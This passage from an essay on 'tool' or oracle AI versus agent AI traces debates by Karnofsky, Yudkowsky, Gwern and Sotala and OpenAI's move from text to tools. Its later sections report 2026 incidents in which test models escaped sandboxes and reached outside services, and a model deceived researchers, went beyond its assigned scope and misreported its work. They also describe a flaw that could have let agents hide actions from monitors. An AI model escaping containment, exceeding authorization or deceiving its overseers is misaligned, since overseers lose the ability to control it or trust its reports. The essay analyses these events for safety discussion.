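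"Describe the plan to the user" is easy to say in English, but programming it is as hard as defining an accurate answer. The program would have to model the user and choose an explanation based on the effect it would have on them, so the danger of manipulation would return. Some plans are also too complicated to explain. A chess computer's reason for a move is a search through billions of sequences of moves, and a doctor who receives a DNA sequence for a cancer cure can't tell from reading it whether it will work.

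Yudkowsky doubted that the calculation could stay simple either. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by inventing new methods and running them on computers. He argued that, unlike a program that scores routes on a map, a tool able to outdo people at such problems would need to do original research and write its own code.

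The two also disagreed about what programmers naturally build. Karnofsky thought most software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied that people notice the software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders in microseconds. In most cases, asking a person is more trouble than the advice is worth. By that reasoning, an AI would remain a tool only while its users' advice was worth waiting for.

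### Gwern's argument that agents learn better

In a 2016 essay, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools commercially and would also become more intelligent. The commercial argument, which extends Yudkowsky's, is that a person who has to approve every action slows the system down, costs money and makes mistakes. As the AI improves, the person corrects it less often but takes just as long to check its work.

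A system that can choose its next action can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to find the exact temperature above which a reaction fails, and there are 1,000 settings to try. A system that picks each test can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about ten tests. A system that learns from settings drawn at random needs about 1,500 tests on average, because it has to draw the two settings on either side of the limit.

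The system can make similar choices about its own computation, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to spend on a hard question, or which change to its own design to try next. Gwern concluded that a developer who wanted the most intelligent system would end up building an agent, even if they only wanted answers.

Karnofsky's reply about data would preserve some of the advantage, since a tool could recommend each of the ten tests for the chemist to carry out. That becomes impractical when a system learns from millions of attempts, as it might when practising writing software. But picking a temperature from a fixed list is a very limited action. Gwern's argument shows that choosing actions helps a system learn, but it doesn't show that the system needs the freedom to take any action. Bengio's Scientist AI relies on this difference, because it is allowed to use tools only to improve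 its predictions.

### Releasing an AI on purpose

Karnofsky had heard the objection that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that a programmer willing to do this would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed, and would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too. He thought the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

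In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala expected ordinary business competition to push companies to give AI more control. A company can save money and react faster by putting a capable AI in charge of more of its work, and its competitors then have to do the same or fall behind. This pressure would begin while AI was still narrow and grow as AI became more general. Large companies might hold back because they had more to lose from a malfunction, which would give start-ups a reason to go first. Sotala doubted that the risk of losses would stop everyone. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million to a software fault in 2012, yet companies still trusted trading programs with enormous sums.

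He saw a similar trend in armed forces. Soldiers once had to give the order before a robotic weapon could fire, but the American military wanted them eventually to supervise the weapon and step in if something went wrong. Operators of some missile defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

Owners might also release an AI because they thought it was harmless, believed that confining it was wrong, or were close to death and had little to lose. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala added that criminals and terrorists might release one. One team's careful confinement would do little good if another team later released its own AI. If ten teams each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their AI confined, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time.

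An AI might even take control without leaving its box. Sotala imagined a company whose AI adviser had never been wrong, so no employee would risk their job by rejecting its advice. The employees would do whatever the AI recommended, even though it would still only be answering questions.

### From text to actions

The ChatGPT of 2022 could not act, but it otherwise had little in common with an oracle. OpenAI opened it to the public without isolating it, restricting the length of its answers or screening the people who read them, and a million people signed up within five days. The system was also far from being an AGI. When OpenAI first gave it tools, the company described the restriction to text as a limitation of language models, not as a safeguard. OpenAI's removal of that restriction is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do with one it believed was preventing a catastrophe.

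OpenAI gave its reasons for adding plugins in *ChatGPT plugins* (23 March 2023). A language model alone could only "emit text", and something else had to carry out any useful instructions the text contained. Plugins would supply current information, perform calculations and take "safe, constrained actions" at the user's request. Users had asked for them since ChatGPT's launch, and outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Twelve companies, including the travel agency Expedia and the grocery service Instacart, built the first plugins, and OpenAI itself provided a web browser and a code interpreter.

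Both of OpenAI's own tools had strict limits at first. The browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and the interpreter ran code in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI said that cutting off the internet made the interpreter less useful but was the right initial tradeoff. Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions, so OpenAI released plugins gradually.

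Developers relaxed these limits over the next two years.

| Date | System | What it could do | Limit at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Reply in text | No tools |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT with plugins | Read web pages, run code, use selected services | Small group of users, no form submission in the browser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's Claude with "computer use" | Move a cursor, click and type | Test version for developers |
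| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Fill in forms and place orders on websites | Users entered passwords and payment details themselves |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Combine research, code and websites in one task | Asked permission before important actions |

Anthropic argued that it was probably better to introduce computer use while its models were too weak to pose catastrophic risks, because it could then start on the safety problems before the stakes were high. Advocates of oracles want developers to withhold the ability to act until they understand the system, whereas Anthropic expected to gain some of that understanding by letting a weak system act. Its approach makes sense if the faults of weak agents resemble those of strong ones, but it means that no strong model begins as an oracle.

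The first tools also made answering harder to separate from acting, because many people wanted browsing and code to get better answers. With browsing, a chatbot can report news more recent than its training data. With code, it can run a calculation instead of guessing the result, so it makes fewer mistakes. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a good planning tool would need to run its own programs. It also fits Gwern's claim that the ability to act is useful even to someone who only wants information.

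By November 2026, OpenAI was offering its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models to subscribers of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, some customers on more expensive plans could choose a mode that produces text up to 4.5 times as fast. If a task has 20 steps, and each takes the AI 30 seconds and a person one minute to approve, the task takes 30 minutes. Making the AI 4.5 times as fast only cuts this to about 22 minutes. Without approvals, the same speedup cuts the time from ten minutes to just over two. Customers who pay for speed therefore have more reason to stop checking each step.

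### Agents that reached outside systems

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, as OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards for a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

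Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several leading laboratories whose models had escaped safeguards during testing. Anthropic also reported incidents of its own. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had gained unintended access to Australian government websites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly.

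These incidents show that developers can lose control of agents in an environment they believed was sealed. They are weaker evidence against oracles. The agents could run programs as part of their tests, whereas a model that can only produce text needs a person or another program to act on what it writes.

OpenAI had noticed a related problem in an internal model trained for long tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it explained that such a model's persistence helps it solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's usual pre-release tests had missed some of these failures, so the company paused access to the model and designed new tests based on what it had learned. Customers value persistence in an agent that has to finish a difficult job, so it is hard for a developer to remove the danger without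 making the product less useful.

### Eleven days without tools

Twice in 2026, OpenAI removed some of its models' ability to act. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The pause in September was broader. On 20 September, a research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to block access. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools, which it defined broadly, so those models temporarily went back to only answering questions.

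The pause lasted 11 days. In a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the trained models, on 1 October. The public learned of the resumption only on 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI continued to release products, including its GPT-6 Sol and Luna models.

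OpenAI used the time to repair the environment rather than to establish that the models had safe goals. It had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. It is less clear how well OpenAI understood the original escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error, while The Geek reports that OpenAI could not establish the exact route.

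On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

When training resumed, OpenAI's models no longer had direct access to the internet. According to The Geek, they practise browsing, searching and using applications in a stored copy of the web. This resembles Chalmers's simulated world, except that OpenAI is using it to train agents. Mistakes in the copy do not affect real websites, but the developers still have to find out whether a model will behave as well on the real web.

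Building the copy took more work than training the models without tools would have. OpenAI evidently thought the practice was worth the effort, which fits Gwern's argument about learning. But OpenAI also sells agents and has to teach them to use websites, so its decision doesn't show whether acting made the models more intelligent or only better at acting.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

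In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards.

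OpenAI described the faults more mildly in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Taking away the model's tools would have largely prevented it from exceeding its authority, but would not have made its reports honest. An oracle that misleads its readers is dangerous for the reasons Armstrong gave.

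OpenAI responded by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra rather than a version that could only answer questions. The release came on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1, and OpenAI promoted the model for complex professional projects such as building financial models. Bloomberg noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and that the two companies were competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI was willing to delay an agent it considered unreliable, but remained committed to selling agents.

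### Which predictions held up

Karnofsky was right that developers can run an advanced AI as a tool. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped its models from using tools, which showed that it could still separate their answers from their actions. Karnofsky was less accurate about who would build agents. He thought anyone who built them to get ahead of rivals would ignore safety, but the companies that built them also tested them, limited them and sometimes held them back.

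Karnofsky's expectation that a tool would have no motive to deceive looks doubtful for models trained as agents. If the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra are accurate, it might still answer dishonestly after a developer turned off its tools and limited it to answering questions. His argument applies better to an AI never trained to pursue tasks, which is the kind Bengio wants to build.

Yudkowsky and Gwern were right about the commercial pressure. Customers wanted AI that could act, and developers supplied it even though they knew some of the risks. Sotala's prediction of deliberate release for profit also fits what happened, although no company freed a confined AI in one decision. Developers added one ability at a time, each with its own safeguards and a plausible use. His further claim, that one team's confinement would not protect the world from another team's AI, remains untested because no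 leading developer has tried to confine its best system to answering questions for more than a few days.
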